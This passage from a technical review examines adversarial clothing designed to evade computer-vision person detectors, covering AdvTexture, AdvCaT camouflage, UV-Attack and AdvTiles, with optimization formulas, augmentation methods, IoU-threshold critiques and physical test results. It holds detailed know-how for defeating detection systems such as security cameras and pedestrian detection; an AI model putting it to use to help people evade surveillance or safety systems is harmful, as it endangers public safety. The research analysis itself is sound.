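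Both stages contribute to the result. The AP was 0.470 with the generator alone and random input, and 0.664 with toroidal cropping alone, applied directly to a square of 300 × 300 pixels. Hu and colleagues also optimized fixed pictures by testing random crops of 150 × 150 pixels. The AP was 0.606 for a picture 300 pixels wide and 0.855 for one 900 pixels wide. A crop covers a quarter of the smaller picture but a thirty-sixth of the larger one, so each part of the larger picture is optimized far less often.

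The generator's advantage over direct changes to the pixels is compatible with Guesmi and colleagues' finding that a generative network restricted their patches, because that network was used to make patches look natural. Hu and colleagues trained theirs only to fool the detector and to produce varied patches.

Plain tiling did much better in a more recent test. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several older prints on a rendered 3D figure against YOLOv5, first as a single patch and then repeated over the whole outfit. AdvTexture's success rate rose from 39.1% to 96.9%. The board patch went from 12.6% to 62.1%, and T-SEA, an ordinary patch from 2023 designed to transfer between detectors, went from 41.2% to 94.6%, about two points below AdvTexture.

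In their test, Hu and colleagues kept the size of the pasted area fixed and changed only which part of the print filled it, whereas covering a whole outfit also adds a lot of patterned cloth. Much of the benefit on a real garment therefore probably comes from the extra area, and the added benefit of treating the joins carefully may depend on the patch.

### Three people turning in a circle

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed AdvTexture on polyester and hired a tailor to make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wore the clothes and slowly turned a full circle two metres from a camera. Each made one video in a laboratory and one on a brick walkway. The researchers took 32 frames from each video, or 192 per garment, and labelled them by hand.

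Against YOLOv2, the ASR averaged over the nine confidence thresholds was 0.771 for the T-shirt, 0.287 for the skirt and 0.893 for the dress, compared with 0.092 for clothing in random colours.

The T-shirt's figure seems to come from the indoor videos alone. The supplement lists 0.771 indoors and 0.714 outdoors, and the paper's comparison of detectors gives their average, 0.743, for the same shirt. The skirt and dress figures may also be from indoors only. If so, each is based on 96 frames of three people. The difference between the dress and the skirt is far too large for this to matter much, but the 12-point gap between the dress and the T-shirt is less certain.

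Hu and colleagues explain the ranking by the amount of patterned cloth in view. This fits the dress, which covers the most. Position probably matters as well, since a skirt isn't necessarily much smaller than a T-shirt. People holding the 2019 board had to keep it near the centre of the body, and a skirt leaves the chest and shoulders in ordinary clothes.

They also made T-shirts to evade other detectors. The shirts scored 0.701 against YOLOv3, 0.930 against Faster R-CNN and 0.855 against Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also traces each object's outline. Random colours scored zero against all three.

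For the YOLOv3 result, Hu and colleagues shrank the video frames by half before running the detector, which a wearer could not do with somebody else's camera. YOLOv3 has three branches for objects of different sizes, and the middle branch produced 62.8% of the boxes on the training photographs. The pattern was therefore probably optimized mainly against that branch, and the people in the original videos were too large for it.

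The digital and physical rankings differ. On the Inria photographs, AdvTexture worked best against YOLOv2, with an AP of 0.362 compared with 0.419 for Faster R-CNN. On camera, the Faster R-CNN shirt evaded detection much better than the YOLOv2 shirt. The rules for counting a detection may partly explain the difference.

### When an oversized box counts as a miss

The main criticism of AdvTexture's results came a year later from the same laboratory. Hu and colleagues had used an IoU threshold of 0.5. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) argue that this threshold can make an attack look stronger than it is, because the detector may draw a box around the wearer that is too big to meet the threshold.

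If the predicted box contains the true one, the IoU is the true box's area divided by the predicted box's area. Suppose the wearer's box is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, an area of 30,000 pixels, and the detector draws a confident "person" box of 250 by 400 pixels around it, an area of 100,000. The IoU is then 0.3. The frame counts as a failure for the attack at a threshold of 0.1 but as a success at 0.5, even though the detector has correctly labelled the wearer as a person and boxed their whole body. A predicted box that contains the true one counts as a miss at 0.5 only if it has more than twice the true area, and at 0.1 only if it has more than ten times the true area.

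For the re-test, the 2023 team put AdvTexture on a rendered 3D figure and ran Faster R-CNN on views from all round the body, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The ASR was 99.98% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 87.05% at 0.3, 21.73% at 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. Subtracting neighbouring figures shows how well the best confident box fitted the wearer:

| Highest IoU of any confident "person" box | Share of images |
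|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 12.93% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 65.32% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20.29% |
| Below 0.01, or no confident box | 1.44% |

So in more than three quarters of the images, the detector did report a person in roughly the right place, but with a badly fitting box. Some of these boxes were too big, but examples in the 2023 paper's supplement show that earlier patterns also tended to leave small boxes inside the wearer's outline.

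The threshold even changes which print works better. AdvTexture scored 99.98% at 0.5, against 85.97% for a tiled version of the 2019 board patch, but at 0.1 it scored 21.73% and the board patch 72.27%.

Three other groups have since measured AdvTexture at the same four thresholds, on rendered bodies in many poses. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) and *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a confidence threshold of 0.5. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used 0.3 and averaged over walking sequences.

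| Test | Detector | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Faster R-CNN | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 8.12% | 12.08% | 37.22% | 62.20% |
| Li and colleagues | Fast R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN | 1.50% | 6.75% | 10.05% | 17.90% |
| Li and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 1.40% | 8.40% | 14.50% | 18.10% |
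| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 76.9% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | YOLOv8 | 28.06% | 26.58% | 27.78% | 26.76% |

Yan and colleagues confirmed the problem for Faster R-CNN but found that the threshold had no effect against YOLOv8. On a fixed set of images the ASR can't fall as the threshold rises, so the small dips in the YOLOv8 row are presumably due to differences between test runs. For YOLOv3 the two tests gave different results, both for the effect of the threshold and for how well AdvTexture works. The tests used different bodies, movements and camera heights, so the detector alone doesn't determine how much the threshold matters.

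The 0.930 against Faster R-CNN is therefore the physical score most in doubt. The T-shirt, skirt and dress figures are for YOLOv2, which none of these re-tests covered. They may also be too high, given the fragmentary boxes that Wu and colleagues saw, but the re-tests don't show by how much.

The right threshold depends on the question. In a crowded photograph, the box around one person may partly overlap somebody standing behind. With a threshold of 0.1, that box could count as a detection of the person behind, even if the detector had missed them. A threshold of 0.5 therefore made sense for Inria, where many photographs show several people. It also suits systems that need an accurate position, such as a robot steering round a pedestrian.

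When only one person is in view, the box can't belong to anyone else. An alarm in an empty car park only has to register that someone is there, so a badly fitting box is enough. A threshold of 0.1 is the better choice here, and it would have suited Hu and colleagues' videos of single wearers. At 0.01, a box that barely touches the wearer counts as a detection, and both the 2023 team and Zhou and colleagues warn that such a low threshold adds noise.

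Researchers have been slow to change the convention. Li and colleagues write that using 0.5 overestimated how well earlier attacks worked, but they used it for the physical tests of their own clothing. The 2023 team adopted 0.1 for the rest of its results. Because AdvTexture's bright repeating pattern is very conspicuous, the team also turned to camouflage and a 3D model of the clothes to make a print that people would notice less easily.

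## AdvCaT, 2023: camouflage trained on a 3D model of the clothes

In 2023, Hu and colleagues set out to make adversarial clothes that people would take for ordinary ones. They gave up AdvTexture's repeating print, so they again had to know which part of the print would end up on which part of the body. Their T-shirt and trousers carry a camouflage pattern, AdvCaT (adversarial camouflage texture), which they optimized on a 3D model of the clothes.

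AdvCaT randomly warps the 3D model of the clothes during optimization to account for moving fabric. The difficult part was keeping the print from getting scrambled at the seams.

### Logos on three bodies

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had already tried 3D modelling in *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*, and their attempt had discouraged the AdvTexture team from using it. They mapped a letter-shaped logo onto a 3D human figure and rendered the figure in front of photographs of streets and parks. A differentiable renderer carried the gradient back from the detector to the logo's colours. All the figures shared one logo image, so updating it on one figure changed it on the others.

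The logos worked on the figures used in training. YOLOv2 missed the figure in 88% of test images with an H-shaped logo and 67% with a G-shaped one, averaged over views within 10 degrees of a reference direction. An ordinary flat patch failed on the same figures even from straight ahead, because draping it over the clothes distorted it. The logos' success rate fell outside the range of views used in training, approaching zero as the figure turned 50 degrees.

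The logos also worked less well on a new body. When Wang and colleagues optimized a logo on two figures and tested it on a third, the mean success rate was 40%. They had trained this logo from a single direction. Logos trained that way succeeded 79% to 86% of the time on familiar figures when tested from the same direction. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a logo can fit the curves of particular meshes too closely, and a real wearer's shirt will never match a mesh exactly. Wang and colleagues tested only rendered images and left printing to future work.

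### A garment made of flat panels

Hu and colleagues built their clothes in Clo3D, a program for designing garments. A T-shirt starts as flat panels for the front, back and two sleeves, as in a sewing pattern. The program assembles the panels into a mesh on a 3D figure. Each triangle of the mesh has nearly the same size and shape on the figure as on the flat panel.

Hu and colleagues call their panel layout a geometrically plausible projection, or GeoProj. A centimetre on the panel is about a centimetre on the shirt, so a tailor can print the panels on fabric, cut them out and sew them together. Many UV maps stretch some triangles more than others, and clothes cut from such a map would not fit.

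At each optimization step, the renderer draws the dressed figure under a random type of light, and the software pastes it onto a background photograph at a random size and position. The team collected 506 backgrounds and kept 130 of them for testing. The simulated camera moves around the figure and more often uses the angles at which the detector's confidence is still highest. The loss is the person score of the detection box that overlaps the figure best.

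Hu and colleagues calibrated the colours much as for the 2020 T-shirt, but used a sixth-degree polynomial instead of a quadratic one. The sixth-degree polynomial predicted colours that were not used in the fitting better than simpler formulas did.

### Camouflage from movable points

AdvCaT imitates digital camouflage, which consists of small rectangular pixels in a few colours. Pixels of the same colour clump together in irregular patches. Optimizing such a print requires a description of the patches that the software can change in small steps.

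A Voronoi diagram provides one. It divides a surface among a set of control points, and every place belongs to the nearest point. Each colour in the palette has its own control points, and moving a point shifts the borders of its patch. In a strict Voronoi diagram, though, a pixel near a border switches colour all at once, which leaves no gradient to follow. Hu and colleagues used a soft version that gives each pixel a probability for each colour:

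$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the pixel, $b_{ij}$ is the position of control point $j$ of colour $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how gradual the borders are. If green, brown and black have one control point each, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a pixel, then with $\alpha = 1$ the pixel has a 67% chance of being green, 24% brown and 9% black. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the chance of green rises to 98%.

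The finished print needs one definite colour at each pixel, and a random draw would block the gradient again. The Gumbel-softmax method gets round this. For each colour, it takes a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ and adds the result to $\log p_i$. Choosing the colour with the highest total would reproduce the probabilities exactly. The method replaces this choice with a weighted mixture of the colours $c_i$:

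$$c = \sum_i c_i \; \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{g_i + \log p_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The softmax turns the totals into shares that add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the largest total dominates. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, random numbers of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 give totals of −0.59 for green, 0.09 for brown and −2.04 for black. Brown has the largest total, although green was more likely. At $\tau = 0.3$, the value used in training, the pixel is 91% brown and 9% green. This is nearly a single colour, but moving a control point slightly still changes the mixture a little. For testing and printing, the team let $\tau$ go to zero, which makes the pixel pure brown.

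Hu and colleagues also let the optimizer adjust part of the randomness by making each $u_i$ a blend of 30% fixed random number and 70% trainable number. A higher trainable share made the attack stronger but the print less like camouflage, so they settled on 70%. A separate penalty pushes control points of the same colour apart so that the patches do not become too small. Zhou and colleagues later reused both the generator and this penalty.

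Wang and colleagues, who made AdvTiles in 2026, object that a limited set of control points makes it hard to refine detail within a patch. The trainable random numbers partly address this, because they can change a pixel's colour without moving any control point. The choice of palette seems to matter little, since every colour combination Hu and colleagues tried succeeded in more than 97% of rendered images against Faster R-CNN.

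### Ratings from 93 people

Hu and colleagues tested whether the camouflage looks ordinary by asking 93 people aged 18 to 57 to rate pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The shirts differed only in their prints, and the pictures appeared in random order on one page.

| Print | Mean score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print | 6.08 | ±1.00 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 | ±1.39 |
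| AdvCaT | 4.89 | ±1.39 |
| NatPatch, a patch from a generative network | 2.54 | ±1.23 |
| Board patch of 2019 | 2.05 | ±1.06 |
| T-shirt pattern of 2020 | 1.75 | ±1.09 |
| AdvTexture against YOLO | 1.72 | ±0.98 |
| AdvTexture against Faster R-CNN | 1.69 | ±0.95 |

AdvCaT scored more than two points higher than any other adversarial print, a difference far too large to be chance. It came within 0.16 of ordinary camouflage. If the spreads are standard deviations, each of those two means has a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between them could be chance.

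AdvCaT was still rated more than a point below the ordinary print. Ordinary camouflage was also a point below, so most of the gap comes from the choice of camouflage. The ratings are for pictures of a T-shirt alone, and nobody asked the raters whether they would notice the wearer. Someone in matching camouflage trousers may attract more attention in an office than one would expect from the scores.

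### What goes wrong at a seam

The 2020 T-shirt had a single picture on the chest, so a warp only had to move colours within that picture. A print that covers the whole garment is split across several panels, so parts that touch on the shirt can be far apart on the texture image, with blank space between them.

In a simplified example, the front panel runs from 0 to 50 cm across the image and the back panel from 60 to 110 cm, with black background between them. A side seam joins the front's edge at 50 cm to the back's edge at 60 cm. To imitate fabric that has slipped 3 cm around the body, the renderer looks up each point's colour 3 cm further along the image.

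In the middle of the front, at 25 cm, it correctly reads the colour at 28 cm. At 49 cm, just short of the seam, it reads the colour at 52 cm, which is black background. On a real shirt, the fabric that slips into this place comes from 2 cm inside the back panel.

Hu and colleagues demonstrate the fault on a rendered T-shirt. Even a mild shear of the panel layout puts black background on the front of the shirt and colours from the back onto the sleeves. An optimizer working on such images would partly fit the pattern to errors that no real garment has. The team did not train a pattern with the faulty warps, so nobody knows how much weaker it would have been.

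### A second layout with the seams joined

Hu and colleagues solve this problem with a second flat layout of the same mesh, which keeps neighbouring points on the shirt next to each other. They call it a topologically plausible projection, or TopoProj. A T-shirt can be flattened like this because it has openings. One opening is stretched to form the outer edge, and the rest of the shirt fits inside it, with the other openings as holes.

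The stretching distorts the triangles badly, so a tailor couldn't cut a shirt from the joined layout. Storing the print on it would also give some parts of the shirt much finer detail than others. The print therefore stays on the panel layout, and the software uses the joined layout only to work out where colours should move.

The team produces the joined layout with a process they call Zipping. It starts with the panels bent roughly into position. Every point on a seam exists twice, once on each of the edges that meet there, and the two copies attract each other. Each triangle acts like a spring, pushing its corners back towards its original shape. The panels slowly close up until the copies coincide.

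Triangles must not flip as they move, because a flipped triangle would overlap its neighbours. The software therefore divides the spring force by the triangle's height, so a triangle resists more strongly as it flattens. It also limits each step to at most half the size that would flatten any triangle. Hu and colleagues zip each sleeve into a tube, join the front to the back, and then attach the sleeves. The trousers have their own layout.

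### Carrying a point between the layouts

To move between the layouts, the software describes a point by its position within a triangle. Any point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, with weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These weights are called the point's barycentric coordinates. The triangle has a different shape on each layout, but the same weights give the matching point.

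For each pixel of the rendered image, the warp takes five steps:

1. The renderer finds the visible point on the shirt, which lies at a place A on the panel layout, and computes its weights within its triangle.
2. The software finds the same triangle on the joined layout and uses the same weights to locate the matching point B.
3. A thin-plate spline moves B to a new place C.
4. The software looks up which triangle contains C, which may belong to a different panel, and computes the weights of C within it.
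5. It finds that triangle on the panel layout and uses the new weights to locate D. The pixel takes the colour printed at D.

In the simplified shirt, the joined layout has the front panel from 0 to 50 and the back panel from 50 to 100. The point at 49 stays there in step 2 and moves to 52 in step 3. That is 2 cm into the back panel, so step 5 maps it to 62 on the texture image. The renderer now uses the colour that would have slipped across the seam on a real shirt.

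The spline in step 3 has its own control points, which the software shifts at random instead of following footage of real cloth.

The five steps change only the colour at each pixel. Hu and colleagues say in their conference slides that they warp the texture during rendering instead of simulating how the mesh points move. The print slides and stretches over a surface that keeps its shape, so the warp adds no folds or shadows and never hides part of the print.

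### Bending the figure

A second augmentation, 3D TPS, does change the mesh's shape. It extends the thin-plate spline from flat pictures to three dimensions, a technique the team took from medical imaging. The software shifts 3D control points at random, and the corners of the mesh's triangles move smoothly with them. The colours stay attached to their triangles.

This spline bends the person and the clothes together, so the result probably looks more like a change of build or posture than a loose shirt moving over a body. Combined with the texture warp, it gives the optimizer figures that vary slightly in shape and in where the print sits. Both warps are smooth, so neither can produce the sharp crease at an elbow or a waistband.

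### Patterns under rising deformation

Hu and colleagues optimized four camouflage patterns against Faster R-CNN to measure what each augmentation contributes. One was optimized with no mesh augmentation, one with only 3D TPS, one with only the texture warp on the joined layout, and one with both. They then rendered the patterns under four levels of deformation. The ranges below are the largest random shifts of the control points, in the paper's units.

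| Level | Texture warp, radius | Texture warp, angle | 3D TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, as in training | 0.1 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 65 | 0.22 |
| Huge | 0.1 | 80 | 0.30 |

The pattern trained without augmentation lost much of its effect as the deformation increased. Training with 3D TPS alone reduced this decline, but the success rate still fell considerably at the highest level of deformation. With the texture warp alone, the success rate stayed high at every level, and adding 3D TPS improved it only slightly. The ranking was the same on a 3D body not used in training, rendered without deformation.

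The texture warp thus accounts for most of the benefit in these tests. A pattern trained with only the texture warp also worked under 3D bending (3D TPS), which was absent from its training. A pattern trained with only 3D TPS worked less well under the texture warp, although this may depend on the ranges the team chose. 3D TPS might have looked more important with a weaker texture warp and stronger 3D bending.

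All the deformed test images come from the same two formulas as the training images. The higher levels widen the ranges of the angle and the 3D bending, but they leave the radius unchanged and add no new kind of movement. A pattern optimized on smooth random warps should do well on other smooth random warps, whether or not real fabric moves that way.

The same reservation applies to AdvCaT's main digital scores. With both augmentations, its ASR was 99.36% against Faster R-CNN, 94.53% against YOLOv3 and 88.77% against Deformable DETR, which uses a different type of network, the transformer. The team optimized a separate pattern for each detector. The scores are averages over 37 viewing angles all around the body, but the figures were rendered the same way as in training, and only the backgrounds were new.

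AdvCaT's scores do not depend mainly on badly fitting boxes. Against Faster R-CNN, AdvCaT scored 99.52% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and still scored 95.18% at 0.01.

The unseen body is a better digital test because its shape did not come from either formula. It is only one body, though, and the trained warps did not fully cover a simple change tested later. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, which reuses the 3D pipeline without the camouflage, found that shifting the whole texture image slightly relative to the panels let the detector find more of the wearers. The paper attributes such shifts on real clothes to differences in people's build.

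To address this, they trained on a texture image 10% wider and taller than the panels need, cropping it at random at each step. The print could then be out of place by up to about 5% of the image's width or height. Larger margins during training made the patterns more tolerant of these shifts.

### The printed clothes

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues made three outfits, each a T-shirt and trousers. One had the AdvCaT pattern trained with both augmentations, another had a pattern trained with neither, and the third had random camouflage. As in the AdvTexture test, three actors wore each outfit and slowly turned a full circle, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per outfit. The camera stood 3 metres away and 1.55 metres above the ground.

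The detector was Faster R-CNN with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The IoU threshold was 0.1, which is a stricter test of the clothes than AdvTexture's 0.5.

| Outfit | Successful frames | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT, both augmentations | 165 of 192 | 85.94% |
| AdvCaT, no mesh augmentation | 37 of 192 | 19.27% |
| Random camouflage | 0 of 192 | 0% |

The augmented outfit did about equally well indoors (86.46%) and outdoors (85.42%). Random camouflage scored zero, so the style of the print alone does not protect against the detector.

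The videos of real outfits are stronger evidence for the augmentations than any of the rendered tests, because real fabric moved in ways that nobody had programmed. The two AdvCaT outfits differ by 67 percentage points, which sampling error could hardly explain even with only six videos per outfit. On the 2020 T-shirt, adding fitted warps had gained 20 points, though over a print that already allowed for shifts and tilts.

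It is less clear why the augmentations helped. Without them, the print was trained on only one exact mesh. On a real person, every part of the print is slightly out of place even before the fabric folds, because the wearer has a different build and the tailor can't sew to the millimetre. The augmentations may therefore have helped more by making the print tolerate misplacement than by making it tolerate moving cloth. This is plausible because position shifts weakened patterns in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* even without folds.

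The physical test also can't separate the effects of the augmentations, because Hu and colleagues made no outfit with only one of them. The finding that the texture warp accounts for most of the effect comes from rendered images alone. They made only one outfit of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to luck in a particular optimization run.

Tests on rendered images can also overstate how well a defence works. The *Single Set* team tried a defence called Jedi, which finds image regions with unusually complex detail and paints over them. Against clothes optimized to defeat several versions of the detector, Jedi ranked first of nine defences on rendered images but fifth on camera, where the clothes evaded it in 87.5% of frames. The researchers attribute Jedi's good digital result to the limited realism of the rendering.

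AdvCaT's 85.94% success rate comes from actors between 175 and 178 cm tall, a narrow range of builds, who turned slowly on the spot. They did not bend their knees or swing their arms as someone walking past a camera would. The team's demonstration video includes a wearer twisting, but the success rate does not cover that movement.

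## UV-Attack, 2025, and AdvTiles, 2026: many body poses against one fixed pose

Hu and colleagues trained AdvCaT on a digital figure that never bent a knee or brought an arm across its chest. In 2025, Li and colleagues published UV-Attack, a print trained on a digital person in thousands of poses. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published AdvTiles, which went back to a figure in a fixed pose and built the print from small tiles. Both printed outfits worked well on camera, so it is unclear how much the poses matter.

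### A digital person in any pose

Li and colleagues needed a figure that they could move freely and re-dress quickly, so they adapted a method that learns a posable model of a person from video. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *UV Volumes for Real-time Rendering of Editable Free-view Human Performance*.

The method is a variant of the neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores a scene as a colour and a density at every point in space. To draw a pixel, the software samples points along the camera's line of sight and blends their colours. An ordinary NeRF of a person stores the clothes' colours in the network's weights, so they are slow to change. Li and colleagues report that one edit takes between 15 minutes and five hours in three other posable models.

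Chen and colleagues don't blend colours. They blend features that encode a position on the clothes:

$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j}\left(1 - e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature at sample point $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the density there and $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point. The weight $w_i$ is the share of the pixel that comes from point $i$. Suppose a line of sight passes through a faint blur at the edge of the body, where $\sigma\delta$ is 0.1, and then hits a sleeve, where $\sigma\delta$ is 3. The blur gets a weight of 0.095 and the sleeve 0.860, which leaves 0.045 for the background. A small network then converts the blended feature into one of 24 body parts and a position on that part's flat texture.

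The result is a picture in which each pixel stores a location on the clothes instead of a colour. To try a new print, the software looks up the print's colour at each location, which takes less than half a second. The gradient also needs to pass only through this lookup, not through the network that models the person.

The pose comes from SMPL, a widely used body model that turns joint rotations into a mesh of a human body. Chen and colleagues attach learned codes to the corners of the mesh's triangles. When the body bends, the codes move with it, and a network computes the densities and features around them.

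For the digital tests, Li and colleagues used people from ZJU-Mocap, a public set of multi-camera recordings. For the printed clothes, they filmed five people and ran existing software on the videos to estimate the pose and the texture positions in each frame.

### Drawing poses from a distribution

A short video shows only some of the poses a person might take. Li and colleagues therefore combined the poses from the target person's video with poses from MPII, a public collection of annotated photographs, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to them. The mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves, each centred on a different posture. It suits the data because most of the 72 numbers that describe a pose cluster around one or two values.

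Bell curves have no limits, but joints do. The software draws an unbounded number $u$ for each rotation and squeezes it into the permitted range:

$$\theta = a\tanh(u) + b, \qquad a = \frac{\theta_{\max}-\theta_{\min}}{2}, \quad b = \frac{\theta_{\max}+\theta_{\min}}{2}$$

For an elbow that can bend from 0 to 140 degrees, $a$ and $b$ are both 70. A draw of 0 gives 70 degrees, a draw of 1 gives about 123, and a draw of 3 gives just under 140.

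Within each bell curve, the joints vary independently, whereas people coordinate their joints, for example by swinging the left arm forward with the right leg. The mixture captures this coordination only to the extent that different bell curves represent different postures, so it probably produces some poses that nobody would adopt. Those poses need not make the print worse, but they are an odd way to test how well it works on people.

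### Expectation over pose

At each step, the software draws a pose $\theta$, a camera position $\eta$, a light $\tau$ and a background photograph $x_b$, and composes an image:

$$x = M \odot g\big(x_{\text{IUV}}(\theta,\eta,\tau),\; \text{TPS}(\tilde C, x_{\text{adv}})\big) + (1-M)\odot x_b$$

The map $x_{\text{IUV}}$ holds the body part and texture position for each pixel. The software repeats the pattern $x_{\text{adv}}$ across the texture images $\tilde C$ and bends them with a thin-plate spline (TPS). It then uses the function $g$ to look up the colours and the mask $M$ to place the person in front of the background.

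The objective is the average detection score over all these draws:

$$\min_{z_T}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\eta,\tau,x_b}\big[\text{Conf}_{i^*}(x)\big], \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, \text{IoU}(b_i, b_{\text{true}})$$

$\text{Conf}_{i^*}$ is the confidence of the box that best overlaps the person, the same loss AdvCaT uses. Li and colleagues call their objective expectation over pose transformation, which is EOT with body pose added to the things that vary. Each of the 300 rounds of gradient descent uses 100 new combinations, or 30,000 in all, with the camera anywhere around the person and up to 30 degrees above.

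A diffusion model makes the pattern by starting from random noise, $z_T$, and removing noise in ten steps, guided by a text prompt such as "horse". The optimizer adjusts $z_T$. Li and colleagues first tried many values of $z_T$ with a swarm search, then refined the best one by gradient descent. They switched off classifier-free guidance, which pulls the image towards the prompt. Without it, the patterns looked less natural but evaded detection better.

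### A body surface instead of cloth

Posing the figure adds effects that AdvCaT's training lacked. A raised arm hides part of the chest, a bent knee foreshortens the thigh, and the print on each limb turns with it. But the surface follows the body, so a loose sleeve can't hang, bunch at the elbow or lag behind a fast movement.

UV-Attack imitates cloth with a thin-plate spline, which Li and colleagues describe in their conference slides as a predefined clothing distortion. The image formula doesn't link this warp to the pose, so a bent elbow gets the same kind of warp as a straight one, although real fabric creases at the inside of the bend.

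Chen and colleagues say their method handles clothes that roughly fit the body but fails on loose ones. A new print can also slide unnaturally over the trousers. Chen's team leaves explicit cloth models to future work. Their figures show wrinkles, but mainly as colours in a texture that changes with the pose. Li and colleagues replace that texture with their own pattern, so these painted wrinkles probably disappear.

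The figure is also less accurate in poses missing from the video. For one performer in ordinary clothes, Chen and colleagues' image-quality scores imply that the mean squared error per pixel was about 2.6 times as high in new poses as in new views of filmed poses. Sampling widely from a distribution of poses therefore gives the optimizer more varied but somewhat less realistic figures.

### How much the poses add in rendered tests

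Li and colleagues drew 1,000 new poses from the mixture and rendered five people in them. They compared three ways of choosing the training poses, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. "R-CNN" in the table is a detector they call Fast R-CNN in some places and Faster R-CNN in others.

| Training poses | R-CNN, IoU 0.1 | R-CNN, IoU 0.5 | YOLOv3, IoU 0.1 | YOLOv3, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pose | 25.40% | 25.50% | 27.50% | 28.45% |
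| Poses from a video | 82.50% | 85.60% | 82.10% | 84.20% |
| Poses from the mixture | 85.80% | 92.75% | 88.40% | 90.40% |

The main result is the 92.75%, which Li and colleagues give as 92.7% in the conference abstract. Most of the gain comes from varying the poses at all. Training on the poses in a video instead of a single pose adds 54 to 60 points, and using the mixture adds another 3 to 7. That further gain is uncertain because the test poses come from the same mixture as the training poses in the bottom row.

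Recorded movements are a better test. The average success rate was 79% on five motion sequences not used in training. In a separate check on 20 poses from one recording, it ranged from 76% to 92%, with an average of 82%. So the print still works on recorded human movements, but around 80% is a fairer estimate of its success rate than 92.7%.

UV-Attack's advantage over AdvCaT seems to come from the varied poses rather than the diffusion model. When Li and colleagues kept the pose fixed in training and testing, UV-Attack scored 98.36% against the R-CNN detector, barely above AdvCaT's 97.20%.

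The success rate also depends heavily on how much of the body the pattern covers. Against R-CNN, it was 23% with the pattern on the upper body alone, 47% with the arms added, 56% with the thighs added instead, and 84% with both. A T-shirt made this way would probably work poorly, no matter how many poses were used in training.

The print also works less well on a new wearer. When Li and colleagues trained it on one person and tested it on another, the success rate fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and movement. Wang and colleagues' letter-shaped logos of 2020 had a similar problem with new bodies, so designers still need to train on people of several builds, even with a model that can take any pose.

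### The printed outfit

For the physical test, Li and colleagues started from a pattern trained on the ZJU-Mocap people and tuned it for another 100 rounds on the new target. They had the pattern printed on long-sleeved tops and trousers, and report a success rate of 85% with the wearer moving freely, against 25% for AdvCaT.

Other figures in the same paper differ. In three phone videos of about a minute each, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the rates were 84% in a hallway, 83% on a lawn and 80% in a library. In the comparison of detectors, the rate was 82% at confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5. The rates were higher, from 92% to 98%, in six other scenes with 100 frames each and the wearer one to five metres from the camera. Li and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could be due to the distance, the movements or the choice of frames.

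They describe the movement as continuous and significant, but don't list the motions or give a result for each wearer. It is therefore unclear how many of the five people the 85% represents, or how much of the footage shows walking or crouching rather than standing and turning.

Li and colleagues also ran the pose ablation only on rendered people. They did not print an outfit trained in a single pose, whereas Hu and colleagues had printed clothes to test their mesh augmentations. The on-camera comparison with AdvCaT is only weak evidence for the effect of pose, because the two prints differ in more than their training poses.

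### A fixed figure covered in tiles

Wang and colleagues trained AdvTiles on a figure made by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a person as many soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends them where they overlap.

Training adjusts only the colours of the clothing ellipsoids. The software varies the camera's angle and distance and the light, and pastes the figure onto street photographs. An image generator made four versions of each of 912 photographs, showing sun, rain, dusk and night. The figure stays in one pose and the software doesn't warp the print, so in this respect the training is simpler than Xu and colleagues' was in 2020.

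The print is a grid of camouflage tiles, each 64 pixels square. Every cell holds one of 76 different tiles. The optimizer can shift the coloured regions within a tile, sharpen or soften their borders, make their outlines more or less wavy, and change how much of the tile each colour fills. Each tile edge has a label, and the labels on touching edges should match.

The optimizer also has to choose a tile for each cell. It keeps a score for every tile in every cell and selects one with the Gumbel-softmax method that AdvCaT used for colours. AdvCaT rendered a slightly mixed colour during training. AdvTiles uses a "straight-through" version, which renders a definite choice:

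$$\hat H = \text{sg}(H - P) + P$$

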